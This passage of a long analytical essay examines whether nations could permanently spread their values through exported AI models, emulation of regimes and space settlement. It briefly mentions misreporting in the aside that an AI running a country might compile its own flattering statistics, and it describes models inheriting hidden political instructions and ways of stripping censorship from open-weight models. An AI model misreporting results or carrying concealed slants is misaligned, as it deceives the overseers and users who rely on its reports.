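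### Whether adapted models keep the censorship

Companies outside China often build their own models from Chinese ones. Ito and Takaguchi identified 19 such models released in Japan by July 2025. Most were based on Alibaba's Qwen, which handles Japanese well and has a licence that permits commercial use. Some were registered as "domestic base models" in a Japanese government project.

The researchers asked 25 models 300 of China's official practice questions and counted how often they refused or opened with a stock phrase such as "As an AI language model". The 17 Chinese models did so 41% of the time on average, compared with 12% for four Japanese models built on Qwen and 6% for four versions of Meta's Llama.

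The four models behind the Japanese average differed widely. Two never refused or hedged, while the other two did so 11% and 36% of the time. One of these, when asked about Taiwan, called the island an inseparable part of China. All four had received extra training on Japanese text, and Ito and Takaguchi couldn't tell what had removed the censorship from two of them.

A model can refuse a question in this test for reasons other than socialist values. One question asks how to use false information and inflammatory rhetoric to win support for Uyghur independence, and a cautious American model might also decline to answer it. Llama 2 13B refused 21% of the questions, while the Chinese model Baichuan 7B refused none. The researchers also asked all the questions in Chinese, so the results may not reflect what Japanese customers see.

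Counting refusals can also miss slanted answers. CEPA describes a study, funded by Sweden's Psychological Defence Agency, that tested original Chinese models and models built on them from ten companies. None was completely free of Chinese guidance, and traces appeared in languages including Malay, Thai and Hindi. When the researchers got Qwen to reveal its reasoning, they found an instruction to be "positive and constructive" about China. A Japanese model that never refuses could still have inherited this slant.

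Developers who set out to remove the censorship have had more success. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) describes two methods that independent groups have used on DeepSeek-R1. Some groups fine-tuned the model on factual answers to the questions it used to avoid. Others found the parameters most closely associated with censorship and edited or removed them. Both methods reduced refusals and preserved most of the model's other abilities.

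A third method is distillation, in which developers train a new model on the answers of an existing one. *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows* (Albergotti, 2026) reports an experiment by CTGT, a San Francisco company that builds customised models. CTGT distilled DeepSeek V4 Flash into a new model and compared the two on 152 pairs of similar questions, with only one question in each pair about China. DeepSeek answered that there was no evidence of detention camps for Uyghurs, but the new model answered that the evidence showed China had held Uyghurs in "internment-type facilities". CTGT tested only one pair of models and doesn't know why the censorship didn't carry over.

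Developers who know about censorship in an open-weight model and care about it can therefore remove it fairly easily, but many will neither know nor care. For example, a company that wants a cheap model to sort customer complaints has little reason to check its answers about Taiwan.

### Why Chinese models give American answers about morality

A model's country of origin makes little difference to how it answers moral questions largely unrelated to Chinese politics. Haslett, Huang and colleagues (*Made-in China, Thinking in America*, 2025) gave two surveys to ten Chinese and ten American models and compared their answers with those of thousands of people in both countries. One survey has 36 statements about moral concerns such as care, loyalty and authority. The other consisted of 19 questions from the World Values Survey about whether actions such as divorce, euthanasia and corporal punishment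 can be justified.

They measured similarity by adjusting for a tendency to give high or low ratings, then treating each set of answers as an arrow in a space with one dimension per question. Arrows pointing the same way score 1, and arrows at right angles score 0. All 20 models' answers were closer to the Americans' on both surveys.

On the World Values questions, a model's average similarity to Americans was about 0.30 higher than its similarity to Chinese people. The regression implies a gap of roughly 0.315 for American models and 0.285 for Chinese ones, about a tenth smaller. On the other survey, whether a model was American or Chinese made no detectable difference. Asking in Chinese, or telling the model that it was Chinese, reduced the gap only slightly.

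The models resembled Americans mainly in how much they emphasised care for others, and in rating homosexuality and casual sex as more justifiable than Chinese participants did. Haslett and colleagues suggest several causes, including the large amount of English on the internet, post-training methods that stress harmlessness, and Chinese developers' use of answers from American models. A joint report by the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House's China committee accuses major Chinese developers of using fraudulent accounts to harvest answers from American models on a large scale.

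Two surveys can't capture a whole morality, and the first distinguishes rather poorly between the two countries. Even the average Chinese answer on it was slightly closer to individual Americans' answers than to individual Chinese people's, though the models' answers were closer to the Americans' by a much larger margin.

The results don't contradict the evidence of censorship, because the studies covered different topics. Haslett and colleagues left out questions about political systems, partly because Chinese participants had not answered them. Chinese regulators test whether a model avoids forbidden political content, discrimination and lawbreaking, and a model can pass those tests while answering questions about divorce as a typical American would. A Chinese model's answers can therefore match the Communist Party's position on Taiwan but differ from most Chinese people's views on sex.

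Even a Chinese model's attitude towards China can vary with the wording of a request. Chupilkin (2026), in *Geopolitical alignment*, asked four models to score two routine proposals for international cooperation, one on customs paperwork and the other on reporting cyberattacks. He changed only which foreign power supported them. The table gives the average scores out of 100, first when the models gave only a number, then when they also had to explain it.

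| Model | US support | Chinese support | US support, explained | Chinese support, explained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 80.5 | 66.6 | 82.2 | 70.2 |
| Claude Sonnet | 72.0 | 54.5 | 72.0 | 53.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 85.0 | 49.9 | 85.0 | 69.2 |
| DeepSeek | 85.2 | 84.8 | 74.8 | 61.5 |

DeepSeek treated the two countries alike when it didn't have to give reasons. When it did, it marked China down by 13 points, citing concerns about data sharing and trust. The experiment was small, with ten runs for each combination of proposal and supporter. But if a foreign ministry used these models to assess proposals, it might adopt an American view of world politics without noticing, even from a Chinese model.

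### How widely people use Chinese models

Chinese open-weight models have spread quickly. *Beyond DeepSeek* (Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues, 2025) reports that Chinese developers accounted for 17.1% of downloads from Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models, between August 2024 and August 2025, compared with 15.8% for American developers. In September 2025, 63% of the new adapted models on the site were built on Chinese models. *Why Is China Giving Away Its AI Models?* (Takshashila Institution, 2026) cites a study of OpenRouter, a service that passes users' requests to many models, in which the share of Chinese open models rose from 1.2% in late 2024 to nearly 30% a year later.

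These figures describe activity on two websites popular with developers, not AI use in general. Most ChatGPT users never visit either site. Counts of adapted models also depend heavily on how "adapted" is defined. *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026) gives more than 100,000 for Qwen, a figure already circulating in 2025, but Ito and Takaguchi found only 5,125 fine-tuned versions listed on Hugging Face in August 2025.

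The House report, published in November 2026, shows more clearly how companies use the models. According to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026), Airbnb told investigators that customised Qwen models help it handle about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and summarise about 250,000 support cases and calls. DoorDash had deployed 25 Chinese model families. Both companies run the models without paying the developers, so sales figures would miss this use. *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) lists low cost, easy customisation and good performance as the reasons for adoption, all of which are unrelated to Chinese values.

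The House Homeland Security Committee argues that a company that adopts a model also adopts the priorities and assumptions of the people who trained it. This is true to some extent, but it hardly matters for most business tasks. A summary of a complaint about a broken shower will be much the same whichever country the model comes from.

Censorship occasionally affects harmless requests. Pan and Xu asked DeepSeek for travel advice about the Mutianyu section of the Great Wall, and it refused, possibly because rocks nearby carry an inscription praising Mao. A customer who got that response from a travel company's assistant would probably be puzzled, but would not adopt socialist views because of it.

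### Whether models change what people believe

Models can change people's opinions when instructed to. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), by Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues, reports the largest experiments, in which nearly 77,000 people in Britain talked to 19 models about 707 political issues. A conversation with GPT-4o moved people's agreement with a political statement by roughly ten points on a 100-point scale, and 36% to 42% of the effect remained a month later. Special training and prompting increased the effect considerably but made the models less accurate.

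Effects on support for candidates are sometimes smaller. In *Persuading Voters Using Human–Artificial Intelligence Dialogues* (2025), Hause Lin and colleagues had models argue for one candidate before real elections. In the United States in 2024, a model supporting Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters towards her by 3.9 points on a 100-point scale. Similar experiments in Canada and Poland moved opposition voters by about ten points.

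A single conversation therefore has a modest effect that mostly fades. Regular conversations would do more, but the effect might not keep growing. Suppose each monthly conversation moves a person ten points and 40% of the accumulated shift survives to the next month. The total shift then levels off at

10 / (1 − 0.4) ≈ 17 points

just after a conversation, and about seven points just before the next one. If the remaining part stopped fading after the first month, the shift could become much larger. Nobody has run such an experiment for years, and a person who used several models might hear opposing arguments from them.

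In these studies, the models were also trying to persuade people about particular policies or candidates, whereas an exported chatbot normally just answers questions. A change of opinion about a tax is much smaller than a change in fundamental values.

Experiments with writing assistants are closer to everyday use, because people who use these tools aren't looking for political advice. In *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues*, Sterling Williams-Ceci and colleagues had more than 2,500 people write about subjects such as the death penalty, some with an assistant whose suggestions favoured one side. The attitudes of people who used this assistant moved towards its position. Most of them didn't notice the bias, and warning them about it didn't prevent the effect. This result is more worrying than those of the persuasion experiments, because people can't easily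 resist influence they don't notice. But the researchers introduced the bias deliberately and measured attitudes soon after the task.

Assistants can also make people from different cultures write more alike. Dhruv Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances*, asked 118 people in India and the United States to write about topics such as their favourite food and festival. An American model's suggestions, which leaned towards things like pizza and Christmas, made the Indians' writing more like the Americans'. The experiment shows convergence in what people wrote, but an Indian participant who accepted a sentence about Christmas may still prefer Diwali.

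### The Lock-in Hypothesis

Small effects could matter more if models learned from the people they had influenced. In *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (2025), Tianyi Qiu and colleagues suggest that this feedback loop could lock in a society's beliefs, including false ones. A model learns common beliefs from human text and repeats them to its users. The users become more confident in those beliefs and write more text expressing them, and developers train the next model on that text.

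In a simple mathematical version, many users and one AI try to estimate the same unknown quantity. The users receive new evidence of their own, but they also treat the AI's belief as evidence, and the AI treats theirs the same way. Let n be the number of users, λ₁ the weight each user gives to the AI's belief, and λ₂ the weight the AI gives to each user's. Beliefs lock in if

nλ₁λ₂ > 1.

Suppose there are 1,000 users, λ₁ is 0.1 and λ₂ is 0.05. The product of these three numbers is 5, so old evidence counts five times as much each time it passes from the users to the AI and back. New evidence arrives at a steady rate, so it soon carries too little weight to change anyone's mind, even if the early evidence was misleading. If λ₂ is only 0.005, the product is 0.5, so the repeated evidence counts half as much after each round trip and its effect fades.

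For fixed weights, a larger audience makes lock-in easier. With 100 million users, weights of just 0.0002 give a product of 4. But this assumes that the AI treats every user as an independent source of evidence. If its developers recognised that users were repeating what the AI had told them, they could reduce λ₂. If the AI averaged its users' opinions instead of adding them up, λ₂ would shrink as n grew, and the size of the audience would make no difference.

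Qiu and colleagues also simulated the loop with language models as users, and examined real ChatGPT conversations. The variety of ideas in the real conversations fell suddenly after OpenAI released new versions, and stayed lower. Their hypothesis predicts this, but new versions may also have attracted different users or encouraged people to use the chatbot for different tasks. People could also discuss a narrower range of subjects without their beliefs becoming less varied.

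The hypothesis also doesn't favour any particular country. A model that learned from users everywhere would tend to lock in some mixture of their beliefs. One nation's values would prevail only if that nation controlled the training and people elsewhere kept trusting its model over the alternatives.

### How far this is from permanent change

So far, neither condition holds worldwide. People can choose between American, Chinese and European models, and a company that dislikes the values of an open-weight model can retrain it. Competition doesn't guarantee a variety of values, since the Chinese and American models in the survey study gave similar moral answers. But if a government tried to push its values much harder through its models, many foreign customers could switch to a rival.

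Models also go out of date quickly. Alibaba released five generations of Qwen, from the original to Qwen 3, within about two years. Developers can change a model's values with each new generation, but they don't have to. In Ito and Takaguchi's test, the 14-billion-parameter versions of the original Qwen, Qwen 1.5 and Qwen 2.5 refused or hedged on 65%, 67% and 63% of questions. The censorship stayed almost the same, presumably because the same government kept requiring it. A model's values can therefore outlast the model, but only while some institution, or a shared body of training text, passes them on to its successors.

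Current evidence falls far short of showing that a nation could make its values permanent by exporting models. The nation would need to prevent foreigners from retraining the models, keep competitors out of the market and pass the same values on to each new generation of models. It would also need to influence users for decades, but the best experiments follow people for only about a month.

The influence could become much stronger if models made decisions instead of only advising people. A government that handed its courts or ministries to a foreign AI would be subject to that AI's values even if no citizen shared them. The bias in Chupilkin's experiment would then affect policy directly. Even so, the values would last only while the government was unable or unwilling to replace or retrain the system.

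## Other states copying a successful regime

A country's institutions can also spread through emulation, when foreigners admire them and voluntarily copy them in their own states. Emulation doesn't require an army or an export industry, and it avoids much of the resistance that wore down past empires, since local people choose and run the institutions. If AI made one country far richer or better governed than the rest, its regime might spread this way even if its leaders had no interest in influencing other countries.

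### Why governments copy one another

In *Introduction*, the opening article of a symposium on the spread of liberalism, Simmons, Dobbin and Garrett (2006) say that policy diffusion occurs when a government's choices systematically depend on choices other countries have already made. They distinguish four mechanisms.

A powerful state or its agents can coerce a weaker state by changing what it stands to gain or lose. The International Monetary Fund (IMF), for example, has made loans conditional on economic reforms, though some governments may have wanted a lender to impose those reforms. Governments also respond to competition when they might lose investors or customers to a rival. After the United States reformed its corporate taxes in 1986, other rich countries introduced similar reforms, and those with economies most like the American one followed most closely.

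Learning means changing beliefs about what works after seeing results elsewhere. In the 1980s and 1990s, rich countries cut public employment when they saw evidence that cuts had helped other economies. They largely ignored evidence that bigger public sectors were good for growth, so what governments learn isn't always true.

Simmons and colleagues reserve the word "emulation" for copying that doesn't depend on evidence of success. Governments that emulate adopt the policies of respected or similar countries because those policies seem proper for a modern state. Between 1950 and 1970, countries of every ideology and income level expanded mass schooling. Many poor countries also ratified welfare-rights treaties they couldn't afford to carry out, and ratification raised welfare spending only in developed countries.

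Voluntary copying, broadly defined, includes learning from another state's results as well as copying for prestige, and the motive probably affects how long the copy lasts. A government that copied a policy for its results has a reason to drop it when the results get worse, while one that copied it for prestige may have adopted only its outward form.

### Waves of regime change

In *Aftershocks* (2017), the political scientist Seva Gunitsky argues that sudden shifts in power among the leading states, which he calls "hegemonic shocks", set off waves of regime change elsewhere. A state that rises suddenly can impose its regime on others, reward them for adopting it, or inspire them to copy it, as Hyde, Edelstein and colleagues (2019) explain in a debate about the book, *Roundtable, Volume X, No. 22*.

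| Shock | What spread | How it mainly spread |
|---|---|---|
| First World War | Democracy | Copying of the victorious United States |
| Great Depression | Fascism | Copying and economic influence, then conquest |
| Second World War | Democracy and communism | Military imposition and aid |
| Soviet collapse | Democracy | End of Soviet coercion, Western pressure and copying |

A shock encourages states to copy other regimes because it seems to show which ones work. Germany never overtook the United States in overall power during the 1930s, but it recovered quickly from the Depression while many people blamed the crisis on the American system. Fascism therefore looked effective to foreigners for at least a few years.

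In *From Shocks to Waves*, Gunitsky (2014) reports that, in a variety of statistical tests, shifts in power helped explain the twentieth century's waves of democracy, fascism and communism. The relationship held after he accounted for domestic conditions and the spread of regimes between neighbours. But the century had only a handful of such shifts, so the result rests on a few events, however many countries the data cover.

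The Soviet case is also less clear than the others. Kyle Lascurettes, a participant in the roundtable, points out that the index Gunitsky uses to measure national power put the Soviet Union above the United States in the mid-1980s. The Soviet score fell only slightly until 1988, then especially steeply between 1990 and 1992. Eastern Europe's communist governments had already fallen by then, so their collapse may have caused much of the Soviet decline. Gunitsky is willing to accept that Soviet domestic reforms caused the shock, but replies that it affected other countries in much the same way as earlier shocks. This is a fair answer for the African countries that held elections afterwards, but it doesn't show that the Soviet Union lost power before Eastern Europe's governments fell.

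There is better evidence that waves recede. *Democratic Waves in Historical Perspective* (2018) lists thirteen democratic waves, and Gunitsky (2014), in *From the Spring of Nations to the Arab Spring*, finds that none has kept all its early gains. He gives four reasons:

- Workers, merchants and landowners can unite to remove a ruler, but they fall out when they have to govern together.
- Surviving autocrats learn from the ones who fell. After Zambia's president lost an election in 1991, other African leaders began advising one another on how to hold elections without losing them.
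- Reformers who have just watched a neighbour succeed overestimate their own chances, and attempt revolutions where democracy is unlikely to last.
- Foreign pressure fades. Western governments pushed African rulers to democratise after the Cold War, but had mostly turned to other concerns by the middle of the 1990s.

Gunitsky compares the result to a stock market bubble, because the enthusiasm that starts a wave also carries it too far. He applies this only to democracy, since foreign armies destroyed fascism and force kept communist regimes in place. Lascurettes thinks most of these causes would weaken any kind of regime. If he is right, and one country's institutions suddenly became fashionable, many of its imitators would probably abandon them within a generation.

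### Form without allegiance in Meiji Japan

Few states have copied others as thoroughly as Japan did after 1868, when a new government took power in the name of the Emperor Meiji. Western powers had forced Japan to sign treaties that limited its tariffs and exempted Western citizens from Japanese courts. The new leaders decided that Japan could escape these treaties and avoid becoming a colony only by building a Western-style state. Several of the most senior leaders toured the United States and Europe from 1871 to 1873 to see what to borrow.

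Japan modelled its first national school system largely on France's and its navy on Britain's. It copied the French army at first, but eventually switched to German methods because Prussia had defeated France in 1871. Its 1889 constitution drew heavily on Prussia's, and its 1898 civil code was based mainly on German law.

The policy achieved its purpose. Western citizens lost their exemption from Japanese courts in 1899, and Japan regained full control of its tariffs in 1911. By then it had also defeated Russia in a major war.

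Japan's leaders used the borrowed institutions to serve their own values. The constitution declared the emperor sacred, and an imperial statement of 1890 made loyalty to him a central purpose of the new schools. Many Japanese came to support Western ideas of individual rights and parliamentary government, but these ideas lost out badly to official doctrine in the 1930s. The borrowing also didn't create political loyalty to the countries Japan had copied. In 1914 Japan declared war on Germany, the model for its army and much of its law, and seized the German-held port of Qingdao in China.

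Japan had borrowed on this scale once before. Its eighth-century Yōrō Code was mostly a direct copy of Tang Chinese law, according to *The Declining Influence of the United States Constitution* (Law and Versteeg, 2012). The code remained Japan's fundamental law, at least in theory, for more than a thousand years. China never ruled Japan in that time, so even a copy that lasts this long may give the original country no control.

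### The US Constitution as a model

Law and Versteeg examined 729 constitutions, from 188 countries between 1946 and 2006, and recorded which of 60 provisions each one contained. Nearly all the provisions are rights or limits on rights. They measured the similarity of any two constitutions with Pearson's phi, a correlation that equals 1 if the lists of provisions are identical, 0 if they overlap no more than chance would predict, and −1 if they are exact opposites.

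The average similarity of other countries' constitutions to the US Constitution was 0.30 in 1946, peaked at 0.31 in 1981 and fell to 0.26 by 2006. Most of the fall came after 1990, when the United States had just won the Cold War and dozens of countries were writing new constitutions. Democracy was spreading, as Gunitsky's theory predicts, but the new democracies weren't modeling their constitutions on the American one.

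The change is smaller than the article's title suggests. By Law and Versteeg's count, the US Constitution contains 20 of the 60 provisions, and the average constitution contains 25. If two such constitutions have a provisions in common, then

phi = (60a − 20 × 25) / √(20 × 40 × 25 × 35) ≈ (60a − 500) / 837.

Twelve shared provisions give 0.26 and thirteen give 0.33, so the whole decline since 1981 is equivalent to less than one provision.

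Elkins, Ginsburg and Melton (2012), in *Comments on Law and Versteeg's The Declining Influence of the United States*, dispute what the decline means. Using constitutions from as far back as 1789, they find that it began in about 1900, and that similarity in rights fell nearly twice as fast in the first half of the twentieth century as in the second. They attribute this to modernisation: later drafters kept most of the old rights and added new ones, such as the right to a healthy environment, which no constitution contained in 1946. An older constitution can therefore influence newer ones that have many features it lacks, as the typewriter influenced the design of the computer.

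This is a good objection to the word "influence", but it also shows how little control the original country has over what later drafters add. Law and Versteeg found no single successor to the American model. Canada's constitution seems to have influenced mainly other common-law countries, and they found no sign of widespread copying from Germany, India or South Africa. Instead, a common list of rights spread that belongs to no one country. By 2006, at least 97% of constitutions protected freedom of religion, freedom of expression, private property and equality.

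The list is also weak evidence of how governments behave. The constitution that best matched the 25 most common provisions was Djibouti's, and no election there has ever removed a president.

### Whether autocracies spread autocracy

Interwar fascism had what the political scientist Kurt Weyland calls a missionary ideology. Today's autocracies mostly don't, according to Bank and Weyland's *Authoritarian Diffusion and Cooperation* (2019). The studies collected there suggest that autocrats now cooperate for practical reasons, especially to protect themselves against Western efforts to promote democracy. Bank and Weyland therefore don't expect democracy to collapse as it did between the wars.

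Democratic Audit's *Dictators don't necessarily favour cooperation with other authoritarian regimes over democracies* (2015) similarly finds little sign of a deliberate plan to spread autocracy. Russia, China and Saudi Arabia are most often suspected of one, but autocratic governments will even let others undermine a fellow autocrat when it suits them. They do sometimes work together to keep their regimes stable, and IFES, an organisation that supports elections, describes a growing body of research on this cooperation. But a government can help a neighbouring ruler survive without asking him to adopt its system.

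Wang (2026), in *PRC State-centric AI Governance Weakens Protection of Rights*, sees China's behaviour as more deliberate and considers its proposals for governing AI part of a broader effort to expand authoritarianism globally. These proposals, including an initiative Xi Jinping announced in 2023, emphasise national sovereignty and contain little about free expression or access to information. They may well make repression more respectable, but a rule that every state should govern AI as it likes gives other governments no reason to adopt the Chinese Communist Party's beliefs. Wang also describes a Ugandan chatbot, built on a Chinese model, that softened criticism of Uganda's own government as well as China's.

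China may start promoting its regime more actively. Gunitsky notes that it has so far preferred to make business deals, but that other rising powers became more assertive.

Autocracy is nevertheless becoming more common. Nord and colleagues count 92 autocracies and 87 democracies at the end of 2025, and find that the level of democracy the average person lives under has fallen back to where it was in 1978. The share of people living in autocracies rose from 50% in 2005 to 74%, and only 7% live in liberal democracies. The United States lost its status as a liberal democracy for the first time in more than 50 years, although Nord and colleagues report that the electoral side of its democracy remains stable.

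These figures don't show the world copying China. India, which V-Dem stopped classing as a democracy in the late 2010s, has about 18% of the world's people and so accounts for most of the 24-point rise. According to Re: Russia, 3.8 billion people live in electoral autocracies, which hold multiparty elections that aren't free and fair. Far fewer live in closed autocracies such as China. Most autocratic governments still find it useful to imitate the form of democracy. The political scientist Staffan Lindberg observes that the present wave is slower than the twentieth century's and usually produces less consolidated and less violent regimes.

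### Copying a government run by AI

The pressure to copy could become much stronger if a country handed its government to AI and then outperformed everyone else. The computer scientist Wei Dai argues in "AGI will drastically increase economies of scale" that copies of one AGI, all loyal to the same person, could work together without the conflicts of interest that make large human organisations inefficient, so one organisation could run much more of an economy. One commenter on the post suggested that if any country put a single AGI in charge of everything, others would find it hard to hold out in the long run.

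The participant compared this with the appeal of Soviet planning. When the Soviet Union seemed likely to outperform free-market economies, many people in the West wanted to switch to central planning, and some intellectuals had already favoured it on theoretical grounds. Military competition would add to the pressure to copy a successful regime. The participant conceded that the example is also a warning against using theory to predict the future.

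Another participant asked what countries compete on, since an inefficient country doesn't disappear. Its voters might choose a new government, but governments competing to please voters sounds much less dangerous. The answer was that slower countries would survive but have less and less say over the future, and that leaders' desire for power and prestige would push many countries to centralise long before that happened.

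If countries that refuse to copy a successful regime become irrelevant, the leader has won by outgrowing them, and its regime hasn't spread. For the regime to spread by copying, other governments would have to see that it works, be able to reproduce the cause of its success, and have no easier way to keep up. They would also have to adopt its values when they copied it.

A regime's early success can hide weaknesses that become obvious only later, as the Soviet economy's fast growth did in the 1950s. An AI-run country might look just as impressive for a decade, especially if the AI also compiled its statistics. Whether rivals could wait for better evidence would depend on how much faster the country grew. If it grew by 10% a year and its rivals by 3%, it would roughly double in size relative to them in ten years, which they could probably tolerate. If it grew by 30%, its relative size would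 increase tenfold, and a cautious government might wait too long.

A rival might also copy the wrong feature of the regime. If the leading country prospered because it had the best AI and the most chips, a government that gave the same powers to a weaker AI would take the risk without getting the benefit. It could rent the leader's AI, but would then depend on a foreign supplier to run its administration. But if comparable models were available, AI government would be easier to copy than the foreign institutions Meiji Japan adopted, because Japan had to train a generation of officers, judges and teachers.

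The Soviet comparison is weakest on whether rivals have less drastic alternatives to copying a regime. When the Soviet Union launched the first satellite in 1957, the United States created NASA and spent more on science education, but kept its markets and elections. A democracy with an AI-run rival could similarly let AI draft budgets and manage factories while an elected legislature set the goals. The pressure to give up human control would be greatest in the armed forces, because waiting a week for human approval could mean defeat in a war between automated forces. It might not extend much further, since the same delay would do little harm in areas such as school policy.

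A state can also copy another's method of government without adopting its values. India introduced five-year plans in 1951, partly on the Soviet example, but kept competitive elections and a large private sector. If developers can align AI with whatever values a government chooses, each country could give its AI its own constitution or creed. But a government that copied the leading state's trained system unchanged might also import some of its values, as some Japanese developers did with Chinese language models. Any state that adopted AI government would also adopt one value, that people need not make the important decisions themselves. If competition favoured AI government and every state adopted it, self-government could disappear worldwide, even if the pioneer's religion, nationalism or idea of justice did not spread at all.

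Emulation could therefore make the world's governments look alike without locking in any one nation's values. The main exception is when the copied system prevents later change. Past waves receded because coalitions split, rulers adapted and enthusiasm faded, and governments could still drop what they had copied. A government that gave an AI permanent power to enforce its founding rules couldn't reverse that decision, even if AI rule was only briefly popular. Most countries would presumably have the AI enforce their own rules, not the pioneer's. The pioneer's values would become permanent worldwide only if every other powerful state copied its constitution as well as its AI enforcement system, and did so before any of them had time to reconsider.

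## Shaping the long-term future without ruling the whole world

A country could permanently affect the future without ruling or converting everyone else. Its most ambitious aim would be for its values to guide every powerful actor for as long as civilisation lasted. It might instead keep a permanent share of all resources, such as a fifth, while others did as they liked with the rest. Or it might set the rules for dividing resources, which could affect how everyone lives even if its own share were small.

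A country could shape the long-term future by permanently securing only a share of all resources for its values. A future in which a fifth of resources serve those values is predictably different from one in which none do, so this would count as persistent path-dependence in MacAskill's sense. It would not make the country's values permanent worldwide, but it is easier to achieve because the country only has to survive its rivals, not defeat them.

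### Why the first division could last

Under defence dominance, holding territory or resources is much easier than taking them. On Earth this has never lasted. Castles favoured defenders until attackers had good cannon, and trenches did so until attackers had tanks. In his Forethought essay on path-dependence, MacAskill argues that defence dominance could last indefinitely if it still held once people had invented every major technology, because no new weapon would then appear to end it. Owners might trade resources or give them away, but the eventual distribution would still depend heavily on who had what at the start.

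He thinks this is most likely to happen with star systems. The groups with the most power at the time of settlement will keep it if star systems go to whoever arrives first, as will the richest bidders if governments auction them. Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better*, also by MacAskill, calls the likely default "seizers keepers" and warns that settlement may come only a few years after leaders realise it is close.

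### How quickly a country could reach the stars

*Eternity in six hours* (Armstrong and Sandberg, 2013) makes the physical case for rapid settlement. It aims to show how easily a civilisation could spread between galaxies, which makes it more puzzling that we see no aliens. Armstrong and Sandberg assume that people will eventually be able to reproduce anything that happens in nature and to automate any task they can do themselves. Because a one-gram acorn can build an oak, they imagine a 30-gram machine, including its AI, that lands on an asteroid and builds whatever it needs.

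The energy would come from a Dyson swarm, a vast number of solar collectors orbiting the sun. Machines would start with one square kilometre of solar panels on Mercury and use the power to launch material into space. After five years of processing, that material would become new collectors, which would beam power back to Mercury to launch more. On these assumptions, the machines would dismantle all of Mercury in just over 31 years, most of it in the last four.

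The swarm would then launch probes at every galaxy they could reach. The table shows how long the launches would take using all the swarm's power, for three types of rocket that could slow the probes on arrival.

| Rocket | Speed (share of light speed) | Galaxies within reach | Launch time, 30-gram machine | Launch time, 500-ton machine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fission | 50% | 116 million | 30 minutes | 938 years |
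| Fusion | 80% | 762 million | 6 hours | 11,400 years |
| Antimatter | 99% | 4.1 billion | 2.3 hours | 4,390 years |

The last column is based on a self-copying probe that an engineer designed in 1980 using very cautious assumptions. Armstrong and Sandberg point out that even 11,400 years is negligible on a cosmic scale. But the length of the launch matters a great deal to a country with rivals, who would have time to respond if it took thousands of years but might not if it took hours.

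A country that launches probes first can also be overtaken by a rival with faster ones. Suppose one country sends probes at half the speed of light, and 30 years later a rival sends probes at 99%. The rival's probes will be first to reach every star more than about 30 light years away, in a galaxy roughly 100,000 light years across. If both countries' probes travel at 99% of light speed, the first country's probes will reach every star 30 years before the rival's. An early lead would therefore settle who owns the stars only if the leader's probes were already nearly as fast as possible.

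### Whether stars would be easy to defend

Beren Millidge's *Space Warfare Seems Mostly Defense Dominant* gives the most detailed argument that defenders would have the advantage in a space war, though Millidge warns readers that he is not a physicist. Rob Wiblin of 80,000 Hours explains the argument using two neighbouring galaxies at war. A powerful laser gives no warning, but the attacker has to aim at where the target was millions of years ago, so it will miss anything that moves unpredictably. A projectile travelling close to the speed of light can steer towards its target, but the defender only has to push it slightly off course, which takes far less energy than launching it. An invading fleet has to slow down, which makes it very visible, and then fight without supplies from home against a defender that can draw on its whole industry.

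These advantages are smaller over shorter distances. Defenders in a galaxy 2.5 million light years away would have nearly 280,000 years of warning of a projectile travelling at 90% of the speed of light, if they saw the launch. Defenders at a star four light years away would have about five months, or two weeks if the projectile travelled at 99%. Within the solar system, the warning would be minutes or hours. Rival countries would begin by dividing the solar system and the nearest stars, where the case for defence dominance is weakest.

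Missile defence on Earth has a discouraging record too. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) notes that the United States spent heavily during the Cold War on a system to intercept nuclear missiles but never got it to stop every missile. *MAD with Aliens?* (2013) assumes that no interstellar defence could work every time, but adds that an attacker couldn't be sure of killing everyone, because remote habitats or colony ships might escape. Defence dominance also gives no protection against an enemy who wants to destroy resources rather than own them.

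A well-prepared civilisation could plausibly defend a galaxy against neighbouring civilisations, but nobody has shown that a country could defend a star system against another country's settlers in a neighbouring system.

### Whether settlements would keep their founders' values

A country could also lose its share if its own settlers stopped agreeing with it. *Can a Referendum Solve Problems of Shared Sovereignty on Mars?* (2025) suggests that people on Mars may see Earth's dominance as exploitative, particularly if Earth takes most of what they mine, and may reject its authority. It recommends investment and political autonomy to keep them cooperative. But autonomy also gives settlers more freedom to develop their own values.

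Other stars would be much harder to supervise. Sending a question to the nearest star and getting an answer takes more than eight years, so the home government would mostly have to rely on the values it had built into its probes. MacAskill imagines probes that carry an AGI and build radio telescopes to receive further instructions. An AGI with a carefully protected record of its founders' values should drift much less than human settlers would.

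The more settlements a country founds, the more likely it is that at least one will abandon its values. If it founds a million independent settlements and each has a one-in-a-million chance of doing so, there is a 63% chance that at least one does. Defence dominance would then protect the breakaway settlement from its founders just as well as it protects the founders from everyone else. A country that wanted to lock in its values everywhere would therefore fail, but one that wanted only a large share of the future would still largely succeed, because it would lose about a millionth of that share.

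### Claiming the solar system

Countries may compete for the sun's energy long before anyone reaches another star. Less than a billionth of it reaches Earth. In his Forethought article on whether one country could outgrow the rest of the world, Davidson argues that a country could use a temporary lead to claim most of the remaining energy. This could raise output about a billionfold if raw materials didn't run short.

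Davidson asks what would happen if a country with 60% of world output tried this. In this example, the world's present resources count as one unit and the new resources as a billion.

If the country can take only 60% of the new resources, it ends up with 600 million units and everyone else with 400 million. The ratio is the same as before, but the division may now be permanent because nothing nearby is left to claim. In another of Davidson's examples, superior technology gives the United States 90% of world output. Normally the others would catch up once there was nothing more to invent, but if the United States claimed 90% of the solar system before they did, it would keep its lead.

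If being first wins almost everything, the country might take 90% or more of the new resources. At 90%, it would have nine times as much as everyone else combined, up from one and a half times. The others would still have 100 million units, about 250 million times what they started with, but they could probably do little to stop the leader from claiming the stars as well.

Davidson doesn't say which outcome is more likely. Other countries could foresee that they were about to become powerless and insist on their share. But the leader might be able to promise credibly to respect their sovereignty, and going first may have advantages.

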